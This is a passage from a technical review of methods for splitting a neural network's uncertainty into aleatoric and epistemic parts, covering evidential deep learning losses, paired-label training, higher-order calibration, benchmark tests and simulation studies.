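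The problem is worse for numerical outcomes with no upper limit, where a distribution-free interval for the mean must have infinite expected length. This is because a rare fault could replace one outcome in a billion with an enormous number. A sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss the fault, yet the fault could shift the true mean by any amount.

### Training on single labels

If a researcher cannot recover the split from single labels, a network should not be able to learn it from them either. Evidential deep learning tries to train networks to do so, usually with a loss that compares the network's second-order distribution with one observed label. Bengs and colleagues asked in 2022 whether training with such a loss produces faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They required that the estimated uncertainty fall on average as data accumulate, and that with unlimited data the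 second-order distribution put all its weight on the true label distribution.

The simplest loss averages an ordinary loss over the candidates. Suppose a network gives equal weight to two candidates that give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The average log loss is 0.44 bits if the photograph shows a cat and 2.32 bits if it shows a dog. If the network puts all its weight on the average, 0.75, the losses fall to 0.42 and 2.00 bits. Log loss is convex, so claiming certainty about the probability gives a lower loss whichever animal the photograph shows. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same holds for any convex loss and any sample size. Even after a single toss that lands heads, the loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the coin always lands heads.

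Developers therefore usually add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from an even spread. Bengs and colleagues argue that a small λ still leads to complete certainty and a large λ prevents the network from ever becoming certain. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) found an error in these proofs. The proofs treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as zero, but it is minus infinity. Complete certainty therefore carries an infinite penalty, so no positive λ produces it.

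The simulation by Bengs and colleagues is not good evidence either. They simulated tosses of a fair coin and calculated the belief that minimised the loss. With λ = 1, the entropy of this belief fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, compared with about 10 bits for an even spread. One would expect that steady fall if the penalty were applied once for the whole dataset. The losses discussed here apply the penalty to every example, and the belief then stops narrowing.

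Shen and colleagues give a more precise account of what goes wrong. They show that several evidential methods with apparently different losses train the network towards the same fixed target. For classification, it is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

1 + p\*(y|x)/λ for each class y.

The size of the training set does not appear in this formula. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the target is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters (6, 6), which has 0.06 bits of epistemic uncertainty however many tosses the network was trained on. With λ = 0.01, the parameters are (51, 51) and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.007 bits. The aleatoric estimate also changes with λ, from 0.94 to 0.99 bits, although the coin is the same.

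Shen and colleagues' experiments with real data agreed with the formula. The epistemic estimates of evidential networks stayed almost constant as the training set grew, while accuracy improved. Jürgens and colleagues, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also criticise these methods, using simulations. Evidential networks can still be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but Shen and colleagues attribute this to training that increases the sum of the parameters on familiar inputs, which does not require a correct split.

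A better loss would probably not solve the problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) looked for a proper scoring rule that would reward a forecaster for truthfully reporting her whole second-order belief. They state that none exists under either of two sets of conditions, but acknowledge that these conditions do not cover every possible loss.

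One of these claims is too strong, because the squared error of the average prediction meets the conditions and is proper, since a forecaster can't expect to score better than by reporting her true belief. But this score is not strictly proper. Any other belief with the same average scores just as well, so she has no incentive to report the spread of her belief accurately.

A short argument shows that no loss on single outcomes can be strictly proper. Let L(Q, y) be the loss from reporting the second-order distribution Q when the outcome is y. A forecaster whose candidates have the average prediction m expects to lose

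Σ m(y) L(Q, y).

This sum depends on her belief only through m. A person who considers every bias of a coin equally likely and a person who knows that the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with equal probability, both have an average probability of heads of 50%. They therefore expect the same loss from any given report, so no loss can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

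Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a Bayesian prior. The alternative they consider is observing draws of the true probabilities, but they point out that p\* is fixed at a given input, so there are no draws to observe.

Shen and colleagues suggest training several networks on random subsets of the data, then training one network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This makes the epistemic estimate shrink with more data but takes more computation. The networks still learn from one label per input, though, so if they all miss the same pattern, they will all predict the same wrong average. Johnson and colleagues showed this with an ensemble trained on many examples of a problem with one input variable. Its uncertainty estimate was low in a region it had failed to fit.

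### Two labels for each input

At any one input p\* is fixed, but it varies across the inputs that a network fails to distinguish, and repeated labels can measure that variation. In world A, the label pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each occur a quarter of the time, so two labels for the same input agree half the time. In world B, only 00 and 11 occur, so they always agree. With two labels for each of ten photographs, all ten pairs would agree in world A with probability 1 in 1,024, so ten pairs give more information about the split than ten million single labels.

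For outcomes coded as 0 and 1, two independent labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the disagreement rate is therefore an estimate of the average aleatoric uncertainty under squared error, which is 0.25 in world A and 0 in world B. The regret can be estimated in a similar way. If y₁ and y₂ are the labels and f is the forecast, then

E[(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)] = (p − f)²,

because the two errors are independent once the input is fixed. With f = 0.5, the product in world A is 0.25 or −0.25 equally often and averages zero, while in world B it is always 0.25.

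Johnson and colleagues use pairs to train a network to report its own regret. The network learns to predict both labels together, which amounts to predicting the first and then predicting the second after seeing the first. If the network already knows p\*, the first label tells it nothing new. If it does not, the first label improves its prediction of the second, and the authors call this cheating. The estimated epistemic variance for an outcome y is

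f(y) × (f(y after seeing y) − f(y)).

In world A this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0, and in world B it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a network's predictions of label pairs are calibrated, they give the correct average and variance of p\* within each group of inputs that the network does not distinguish. The result requires the two labels in each pair to be independent draws from p\*(y|x). Training encourages calibration but does not guarantee it.

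For two classes, they avoid the second requirement by using a separate set of paired labels. They rescale the network's variance estimates using the product of errors above, which gives valid confidence intervals for p without assumptions about p\* or the quality of the network. Barber's theorem does not apply, because it assumes one label per input. If the rescaled variance is 0.0004, the 95% interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the forecast. The guarantee holds on average over inputs, so the interval can be wrong more than 5% of the time for some kinds of photograph.

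They tested the method on small photographs with at least 50 human labels each, using the label frequencies as p\*. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's average estimate of epistemic variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, both summed over classes.

| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
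|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair-trained network, distance-aware design | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's reported variance did not change when its actual error almost tripled, whereas the pair-trained networks' estimates rose with the error. All the methods received the same two labels per image during the final stage of training, but the others treated the two labels as separate examples, so the advantage came from using them as pairs. Some pair-trained networks overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

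The method also works when the outcome is a sentence. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on pairs of true statements about the digits of π, such as that a certain digit is even. They divided the probability of each statement by its probability after the model had seen the same statement once. A ratio of 1 means that the model had nothing to learn from seeing the statement. If the model is calibrated, one minus the ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the statement is false. The share of false statements was generally slightly below this limit. The ratio should never exceed 1, but it was 10,000 or more for a few malformed sentences.

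### Higher-order calibration

Pairs of labels determine the variance of p\* within a group, but the entropy split depends on the full distribution. For example, three groups of photographs could each have half their labels equal to 1 and a third of their pairs disagreeing. In the first group, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the second, half are 0.21 and half are 0.79. In the third, two thirds are 0.5, a sixth are 0 and a sixth are 1. The average entropies are 0.72, 0.74 and 0.67 bits, but no number of pairs would distinguish the groups.

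Ahdritz and colleagues therefore generalise the idea to k independent labels per input. They call a predictor higher-order calibrated if the second-order distribution it outputs matches the distribution of p\* across all the inputs that receive that output. For the X-rays with a 50% forecast, the correct output puts all its weight on 50% if the scans are all ambiguous, and splits it evenly between 0% and 100% if half are clear positives and half are clear negatives.

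They prove that, for a higher-order calibrated predictor, the conditional entropy equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over the inputs with the same output, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of p\* from that group's mean. The proof requires no assumption about the data-generating distribution. The guarantee holds only for the group as a whole, so a predictor that gives the same output for a blurred photograph and a hairless cat can be higher-order calibrated and still split the uncertainty incorrectly for both.

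Nobody can check this property exactly, because that would require knowing p\*. With k labels per input, one can check whether the predictor gives the right frequencies for the possible sets of k labels. If it does, its second-order distribution differs from the true one by at most (number of classes)/(2√k), measured as the average total difference in class probabilities. Reducing this bound to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input with two classes and 2,500 with ten. With two classes, the squared-error split needs only two labels per input, but the entropy split needs more as the required accuracy increases.

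Their simplest method groups inputs for which an ordinary classifier makes similar predictions. It then collects k labels for each input in a sample from each group, and uses the distribution of these inputs' label frequencies as the second-order distribution for the whole group. The amount of data that guarantees accuracy grows quickly with the number of classes. With ten labels per input, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 2,100 inputs per group for two classes and about 13 million for ten classes. These amounts are sufficient but not necessary, and the method worked with far less data in practice.

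Ahdritz and colleagues applied it to the same kind of photographs that Johnson and colleagues used, with 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The error of the aleatoric estimate fell as k increased, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects that people recognised easily but that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures on which the human labellers disagreed.

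Both methods need labels that are independent given the input. If the second labeller copies the first, world A produces only matching pairs and looks like world B. Independent labels are easy to get when the outcome is another model's answer, since one can sample the model repeatedly, and possible to get when it is a human judgement. But a hospital observes only one outcome per patient. When a prognosis is based on detailed records that never recur, the two worlds cannot be told apart without assuming that similar patients face similar risks.

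## Indirect tests with unfamiliar inputs, added noise and withheld data

Most datasets have one label per input, so researchers usually test a split indirectly, by checking whether the estimates behave as the definitions imply. For example, they can show the network a kind of photograph it has never seen and check that the epistemic estimate goes up. They can also change the amount of training data or the share of random labels and record how each estimate changes. Each test relies on an assumption about the true uncertainties.

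| Test | Expected result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the two estimates across many inputs | Little correlation | The true quantities are unrelated |
| Show the network out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training inputs | Epistemic estimate is higher than on familiar inputs | The network is ignorant wherever inputs are unfamiliar |
| Let the network choose which examples people label next | Choosing by the epistemic estimate lowers the error fastest | The most useful label is where ignorance is greatest |
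| Withhold training data | Epistemic estimate rises, aleatoric estimate stays the same | The true aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on the training set |
| Randomise some training labels | Aleatoric estimate rises, epistemic estimate stays the same | Noisier labels do not make the truth harder to learn |

Only the assumption about withheld data holds in general, because the size of the training set has no effect on p\*(y|x).

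### Estimates that rise and fall together

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh reimplemented nineteen methods and compared them on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. All methods on a dataset shared one network design. On ImageNet, they trained a pretrained network for 50 more passes through the data and ran each method with five random seeds. One method needed too much memory for ImageNet.

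Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution, so the entropy formulas can split their uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two parts across test images. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Corrupting the test images, which should add epistemic uncertainty, barely lowered the correlations on ImageNet.

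Some correlation between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet than clear ones and networks have therefore learned less about them. To estimate how much correlation is unavoidable, the researchers used images that several people had labelled and took the entropy of the label frequencies as the true aleatoric uncertainty. Its rank correlation with the methods' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the formulas caused the much higher correlations between the methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

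The true correlation could be higher than 0.45, because the calculation still uses estimated epistemic uncertainty. Errors in an estimate usually weaken its correlation with other quantities. For example, if the true correlation were 0.9, and the epistemic estimate had a correlation of 0.5 with true epistemic uncertainty and otherwise random errors, the calculation would give 0.45.

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to the correlation test itself. They prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated, good estimates of them must be correlated too. The earlier example with four observations is an extreme case, because its repeated-training regret was proportional to the aleatoric variance. If every input has the same number of observations, both true quantities rank the inputs identically, and a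 perfect method's two estimates would have a rank correlation of 1. In experiments where researchers could calculate both quantities, the true correlation was 0.42 on a dataset with generated outcomes and 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images with many human labels each.

De Jong and colleagues go too far when they call a high correlation a sign of a well-calibrated model. Perfect estimates of the two uncertainties would be exactly as correlated as the true values, so a correlation of 0.99 counts against a method unless the true values are almost as correlated. A correlation that high also makes the split useless for sorting inputs. A developer who wants to send hairless cats to an expert and discard blurred photographs needs some images to score high on one estimate and low on the other, and at 0.99 hardly any do.

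A low correlation is not evidence of success either, since two sets of random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The benchmark's most promising combination paired the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image lies from the training classes in the network's internal representation. The correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to the entropy of the human labels, as an epistemic estimate should be.

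Almost all the other methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of the human labels on ImageNet. The highest possible value is below 1 by an unknown amount, because people agreed completely on many images, which all tie at zero entropy. The epistemic estimates from the entropy split did notably well on this aleatoric task. Rankings of the methods also carried over poorly between datasets. The rank correlation between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rankings was 0.08 for agreement with human labels and 0.37 for detecting corrupted images.

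### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The usual measure of detection is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. On ImageNet, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* used as its unfamiliar inputs test images corrupted strongly enough to lower the network's accuracy by 27%. The aleatoric part of the entropy split almost always detected these images better than the epistemic part, though the epistemic part should do better if the split works as its users suppose.

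The Mahalanobis method did best because it was the only one trained on examples of corrupted images, and those examples were corrupted as strongly as the test images. When the corruption was one step stronger, two kinds of ensemble did better, and when it was two steps stronger, the Mahalanobis method did worse than an ordinary network.

De Jong and colleagues trained networks without one of the classes, then tested whether each estimate could pick out images of the missing class. They expected the aleatoric estimate to score near 50%, because a network cannot learn the noise level of a class it has never seen. With the entropy split and deep ensembles, both estimates averaged 74% over four datasets. One explanation they consider is that the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same internal representation as familiar ones.

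It might seem that a better epistemic estimate would always detect unfamiliar inputs better. But detection has a known best score, and it is a different quantity. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x and p_out(x) the density of unfamiliar ones. By a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the score that catches the most unfamiliar inputs for any given rate of false alarms is

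p_out(x) / p_in(x).

This ratio depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from. Epistemic uncertainty does not, because it depends on what the network learned in training.

Suppose 90% of the training photographs show common cat breeds and 10% show rare breeds, and a perfect method assigns more epistemic uncertainty to the rare breeds. A researcher tests the method on photographs from two other collections.

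| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rare breeds | 90% | 1% |
| Density ratio for rare breeds | 9 | 0.1 |
| Density ratio for common breeds | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| Detection score of the perfect epistemic estimate | 90% | 45.5% |

The estimates are the same and correct in both tests, yet the method looks excellent on collection A and worse than guessing on collection B. Benchmarks normally use inputs that are rare or absent in the training data, so they resemble collection A. Any score that rises where training data is sparse will do well on such inputs, whether or not its values are accurate.

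An input can also be far from the training data without causing much epistemic uncertainty, depending on what the modeller assumes. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a relationship that the modeller knows to be linear. A few well-spread points then determine the line, so confident predictions outside the range of the data may be justified.

### Choosing the next label

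Active learning is a less direct test of an epistemic estimate than it appears. The test checks whether choosing examples to label by the epistemic estimate lowers the error faster than choosing them by total uncertainty. A label is supposed to remove ignorance, so a faster fall would suggest that the estimate has found what the network does not know. However, if the aim is the lowest possible error after one more label, the best score for a candidate is the expected fall in error, averaged over future inputs, after retraining with its label. This score depends on how many other predictions the label would improve, while the epistemic uncertainty at an input concerns only that input.

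Suppose all photographs of rare breeds share one unknown probability of some label, and all photographs of common breeds share another. The network has no labels for the rare breeds, so its belief about their probability is uniform. For the common breeds it has one positive and one negative label, which gives a Beta(2, 2) belief. One more label is expected to reduce the variance V of a Beta(a, b) belief by V/(a + b + 1).

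| | Rare breeds | Common breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| Expected fall from one label | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Share of future photographs | 1% | 99% |
| Expected fall in average squared error | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |

Epistemic uncertainty is higher for the rare breeds, but a label for a common breed is about 36 times as useful. Even a method that separated the two kinds of uncertainty perfectly would choose the wrong breed to label if it always picked the one with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

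Noise matters as well. For a numerical outcome, let v be the epistemic variance of the mean at an input and s the variance of the noise. If both are normally distributed, measuring one outcome reduces the epistemic variance there by

v² / (v + s).

With v = 1 and s = 9, the reduction is 0.1. With v = 0.5 and s = 0.1, it is 0.42. The second is the better choice even though it has half the epistemic uncertainty, because its outcome is more informative. The best score therefore uses both uncertainties, even when only the error at that one input matters.

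De Jong and colleagues give another reason to distrust this test. If the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are correlated, an accurate aleatoric estimate may track the true epistemic uncertainty better than a poor epistemic estimate does, so it may also be better for choosing examples. The result then shows which estimate is more accurate, but not whether the method separated the two uncertainties.

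### Changing one uncertainty at a time

Controlled experiments avoid some of these difficulties by changing one type of uncertainty and checking the estimates of both. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) generated data from the function x sin x, with noise that grew with x. They trained networks on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and tested them on points up to 15. Monte Carlo dropout overestimated the epistemic uncertainty within the training range. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate levelled off beyond x = 10, although the true noise kept growing.

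The flat estimate is weaker evidence of failure than they suggest, because the data contain no information about the noise beyond 10. The more damaging finding was that the epistemic estimates also depended on the loss function. A loss that puts more emphasis on noisy points raised the ensemble's epistemic estimate beyond the training range but lowered that of Flipout, a method that gives each network weight its own random variation.

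They also trained networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces, each labelled by ten people, and examined the five test images on which the labellers disagreed most. The aleatoric estimates mostly resembled the spread of the human labels. The epistemic estimates differed from method to method, although the networks had nearly the same design, and Flipout's were zero for all five images.

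De Jong and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a score. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, then in a separate experiment on all the data with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled. The true uncertainties are unknown, so they used the loss of accuracy in their place. When they withheld data, they attributed the loss to epistemic uncertainty, and when they shuffled labels, to aleatoric uncertainty. For each experiment they calculated the correlation of each average estimate with the loss of accuracy. Let r(a, noise) be the correlation for the aleatoric estimate when labels are shuffled, r(e, data) the one for the epistemic estimate when data are withheld, and so on. The error is

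¼ [ |r(a, noise) − 1| + |r(e, data) − 1| + |r(a, data)| + |r(e, noise)| ].

A perfect score is 0. A method that reports total uncertainty as both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty would have correlations near 1 throughout and an error of about 0.5. A method that scores above 0.5 therefore does worse than one that doesn't try to separate them.

The table gives the size of each correlation, ignoring its sign, for deep ensembles with the entropy split.

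| | Aleatoric, labels shuffled (ideal 1) | Epistemic, data withheld (ideal 1) | Aleatoric, data withheld (ideal 0) | Epistemic, labels shuffled (ideal 0) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.73 | above 0.90 | above 0.90 | 0.55 |
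| Total uncertainty under both names | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The uncertainty estimates of networks trained from scratch respond to the changes they should, but the aleatoric estimate also changes when only the amount of data does. The ImageNet row is based on only four amounts of data, four noise levels and one run. An alternative method, in which each network outputs a mean and a variance for every class score, did worse. Its average error over four datasets ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, depending on how the researchers obtained the second-order distribution.

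The score uses correlations, so it does not depend on the size of an estimate. An epistemic estimate close to zero can score well as long as its tiny changes go in the right direction. With the entropy split, Flipout had the lowest average error, 0.36, compared with 0.43 for deep ensembles, although de Jong and colleagues name deep ensembles as the best method.

The clearest failure in these experiments is that the aleatoric estimate changes when training data are withheld, even though the true aleatoric uncertainty stays the same. The direction of the change is also inconsistent. As the training set grew, the estimate rose in most of de Jong and colleagues' runs, but Wimmer and colleagues saw it fall. It also fell for most methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, increasing the training data from 10% to 100% lowered the aleatoric estimate from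 0.235 to 0.084 and the epistemic estimate from 0.161 to 0.037.

Training time may account for much of the difference. De Jong and colleagues gave networks with less data proportionally more passes through it. When they instead kept the number of passes fixed on a simple two-class problem, networks with little data underfitted (learned too simple a boundary) and gave higher aleatoric estimates. A high aleatoric estimate may therefore mean that a network needs longer training.

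The shuffled labels are a less reliable test, because noise also makes the truth harder to learn. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads and sees ten tosses. The variance of the posterior is 0.006 if all ten are heads and 0.019 if five are. Correct epistemic uncertainty should therefore usually rise when labels become noisier, but the test counts that rise as an error. De Jong and colleagues expect epistemic uncertainty to stay roughly stable except in extreme cases, which is more plausible when there are many labels for each kind of input.

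This objection also applies to the noise experiments of Toure and Stephens, who replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones. They divided the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric estimate, so a ratio of 0 means the epistemic estimate did not change and 1 means both rose by the same percentage. When they trained a Bayesian network from scratch and used mutual information as the epistemic estimate, the ratio was at most 0.04 on both Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. When they put a Bayesian final layer on a frozen pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.83. The large ratios suggest poor separation, but the near-zero ones could mean either that the separation is clean or that the epistemic estimate does not respond to the added difficulty.

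Toure and Stephens suggest that the high correlations in the 2024 benchmark reflect its use of pretrained networks as much as the formulas. Pretraining could explain part of the ImageNet result but not the even higher correlations on CIFAR-10, where the benchmark trained most networks from scratch. The benchmark's correlations also compare individual images, while the tests with withheld data and random labels compare averages over a whole test set. As de Jong and colleagues acknowledge, a method can respond correctly on average and still give a blurred photograph and a hairless cat the same aleatoric and epistemic estimates. In both comparisons with pretrained networks, the network designs differed as well as the training.

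The most favourable result for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty comes from regression. Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues, in *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models* (2024), predicted weekly demand for industrial gas from 29 time series covering seven years. They divided the series into groups of low, medium and high variability, removed 98% of the medium group's training data, and compared models trained on the remaining data with models trained on all of it. On the medium group, errors rose and the width of the aleatoric interval did not change significantly. The epistemic indicator rose significantly for random forests, dropout networks and deep ensembles, but not for evidential deep learning. Little changed on the other groups.

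Results were more mixed across eight variants of the experiment, on real and synthetic data. Ensembles and dropout networks passed almost all of them, random forests failed on the high-variability group, and evidential learning failed nearly all of them. All four methods scored low when the withheld data came from the low-variability group, so they had trouble assigning high epistemic uncertainty to inputs whose outcomes vary little. The indicator, −ln(1 + aleatoric/epistemic), also rises when the aleatoric estimate falls and the epistemic estimate stays the same. Passing the test therefore shows that the ratio between the two moved in the right direction, not that either estimate was correct.

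### Larger networks, smaller estimates

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* that larger networks disagreed less, although one might expect them to disagree more because a more flexible model should have at least as many ways to fit a fixed amount of data. On MNIST, the mutual information of both ensembles and dropout networks fell as the hidden layers grew wider, while accuracy held up. On CIFAR-10, they expected mutual information to be highest for large networks trained on few images, but it dipped there instead. An ensemble of ten image classifiers became more uncertain as its training set grew to about 1,000 images, and less uncertain after that.

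The fall in epistemic uncertainty with network size does not by itself prove an error, because large networks may generalise more consistently from the same data. The low estimates for networks trained on little data are harder to defend. People can easily recognise most CIFAR-10 images, so when a network trained on a few hundred of them makes many mistakes, the cause is a lack of knowledge and the epistemic estimate should be high. The low estimates also affected the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When Fellaji and Pennerath used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs, detection was worse than guessing for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data.

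*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes that averaging networks within each ensemble member can hide epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four networks give a photograph cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. As an ensemble of four, they have 0.53 bits of mutual information and 0.47 bits of conditional entropy. If the ensemble instead has two members, each the average of a 0.9 network and a 0.1 network, both members predict 0.5, so the mutual information is zero and the conditional entropy is 1 bit. The networks and their average prediction are the same, but all the disagreement now counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

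Kirsch showed the effect with ten such groups of networks trained on four points from a sine curve. As the number of networks per group increased from 1 to 64, the disagreement between groups shrank towards zero, even though four points leave most of the curve undetermined. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts internally like an average of many smaller ones, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch supported this by extracting smaller sub-networks from single large networks, which recovered some of the missing disagreement, but accepts that other explanations could fit.

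According to Heiss and colleagues, the disagreement also depends on the batch size, learning rate and regularization, and on whether each member trains on all the data or on a random resample. Developers usually choose these settings for accuracy, without considering how much the members will disagree. In one of de Jong and colleagues' experiments, changing only the dropout rate substantially changed the error score, and the rate with the best score lowered accuracy.

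On MNIST, Kirsch found that as networks got wider, their mutual information fell, but they got slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar. Both can happen because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every epistemic estimate by 100 would leave the detection score, every rank correlation and de Jong and colleagues' error score unchanged, but it would lead a developer to attribute less of the uncertainty to ignorance.

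## Simulations in which the data-generating distribution is known

Simulations can show whether uncertainty estimates have the right size, which a test that uses only the ranking of the inputs cannot. The experimenters choose the true function and the noise, so they know the aleatoric uncertainty at every input and can measure any predictor's error exactly. They can also repeat the training on fresh datasets to see how much the predictions vary.

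### Estimating the reference distribution

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a distribution of inputs, a true function and a noise level at each input. Together they make up the data-generating distribution.
2. Draw many training sets of the same size from it.
3. Train the same kind of network on each training set, from several random starts.
4. At each test input, calculate the variance of all the predictions and the bias, which is the distance between their average and the true function.
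5. Train the method under test on one training set, and compare the uncertainty it reports with the results of step 4.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that only two datasets and two random starts are possible, which gives four networks. At some input the true value is 2, and the networks predict the following.

| | Start 1 | Start 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
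| Dataset 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In each row, the predictions lie 0.2 on either side of their average, so the procedural component of the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. The row averages lie 0.4 on either side of the overall average, 1.6, so the data component is 0.16. The squared bias is (1.6 − 2)² = 0.16. The repeated-training regret is the sum of all three, 0.36. A deep ensemble trained on one of the datasets covers only one row, so its estimate is 0.04, a ninth of the total.

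A developer with a single dataset cannot follow these steps. Step 2 requires new data, and a developer who had a hundred datasets would normally combine them into one larger training set. Step 4 requires the true function, but ordinary datasets contain only noisy outcomes.

### Evidential networks compared with the reference

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens et al., 2024) uses this procedure to test whether the second-order distribution that an evidential network outputs matches the reference distribution, which is the spread of the predictions in step 4. Before the simulations, the paper proves three theorems about the losses used to train these networks.

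The two forms of loss are an inner loss, which scores the average of the candidate predictions against the label, and an outer loss, which scores each candidate against the label and averages the scores.

The first theorem shows that an inner loss usually leaves the second-order distribution undetermined. In classification, the Dirichlet parameters (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give an average prediction of 50%, so they have the same loss whatever the label is. For numerical outcomes, the network outputs four parameters, but the averaged prediction, a heavy-tailed bell curve called Student's t-distribution, has only three. The extra parameter can change the split between aleatoric and epistemic variance without changing the prediction. For example, one setting gives an aleatoric variance of 1.8 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, and another gives the reverse. Both predict the same curve with a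 total variance of 2, so they have the same loss however much data there is.

When the outcomes are counts, such as accidents per day, the loss does determine a unique second-order distribution, but the spread of that distribution measures how much more the counts vary than they would at a fixed rate. If they do vary more, the spread remains no matter how much data the network is trained on.

Bengs and colleagues showed that, in classification, complete certainty minimises a convex outer loss that has no penalty. The second theorem extends this result to numerical outcomes and counts, assuming the network is flexible enough to be certain at every training input.

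The third theorem covers losses with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from a uniform distribution. For every data-generating distribution, there is some λ and some input at which the second-order distribution differs from the reference. This result is weak because λ may be zero and a single input is enough, so it doesn't rule out a λ that works at almost every input.

The third theorem relies on the fact that minimising a loss plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the penalty, summed over all training inputs, below some limit. Jürgens and colleagues therefore describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" that the network cannot exceed. In effect, the limit sets a minimum on the uncertainty, because it prevents the network from moving too far from an even spread. An outer loss pushes the uncertainty down to that minimum, so λ largely determines how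 much epistemic uncertainty the network reports.

The example of a fair coin shows when such a budget is right. According to the formula of Shen and colleagues, a penalized outer loss drives the belief about the coin towards a distribution with variance 0.25/(3 + 1/λ). Across datasets of N tosses, the observed frequency of heads has variance 0.25/N. The two variances are equal if λ = 1/(N − 3), so λ = 0.01 is about right for 100 tosses but ten times too large for 1,000. A developer could adjust λ for one coin, but a network that learns a function effectively has a different N at every input, depending on how far it generalises from neighbouring examples, so no single λ will fit everywhere.

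A penalised inner loss does worse on the coin. If half the tosses land heads, the uniform distribution over biases minimises both the loss and the penalty. The network should therefore output that distribution, which represents complete ignorance of the bias, even after a million tosses.

For the simulation, Jürgens and colleagues used two classes, with a true probability of

0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx).

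The training inputs were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, where the probability rises from 50% to 90% and falls back. The test inputs ran from 0 to 1, so half of them lay outside the training range. The experimenters drew training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. To estimate the reference, they redrew the training set 100 times and trained an ordinary network on each. The evidential networks also had two hidden layers of 32 units, but two outputs instead of one.

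| Loss | Result compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Outer, no penalty | Almost no spread |
| Outer, λ = 0.01 | Wider, but still far from the reference, especially where there were no training data |
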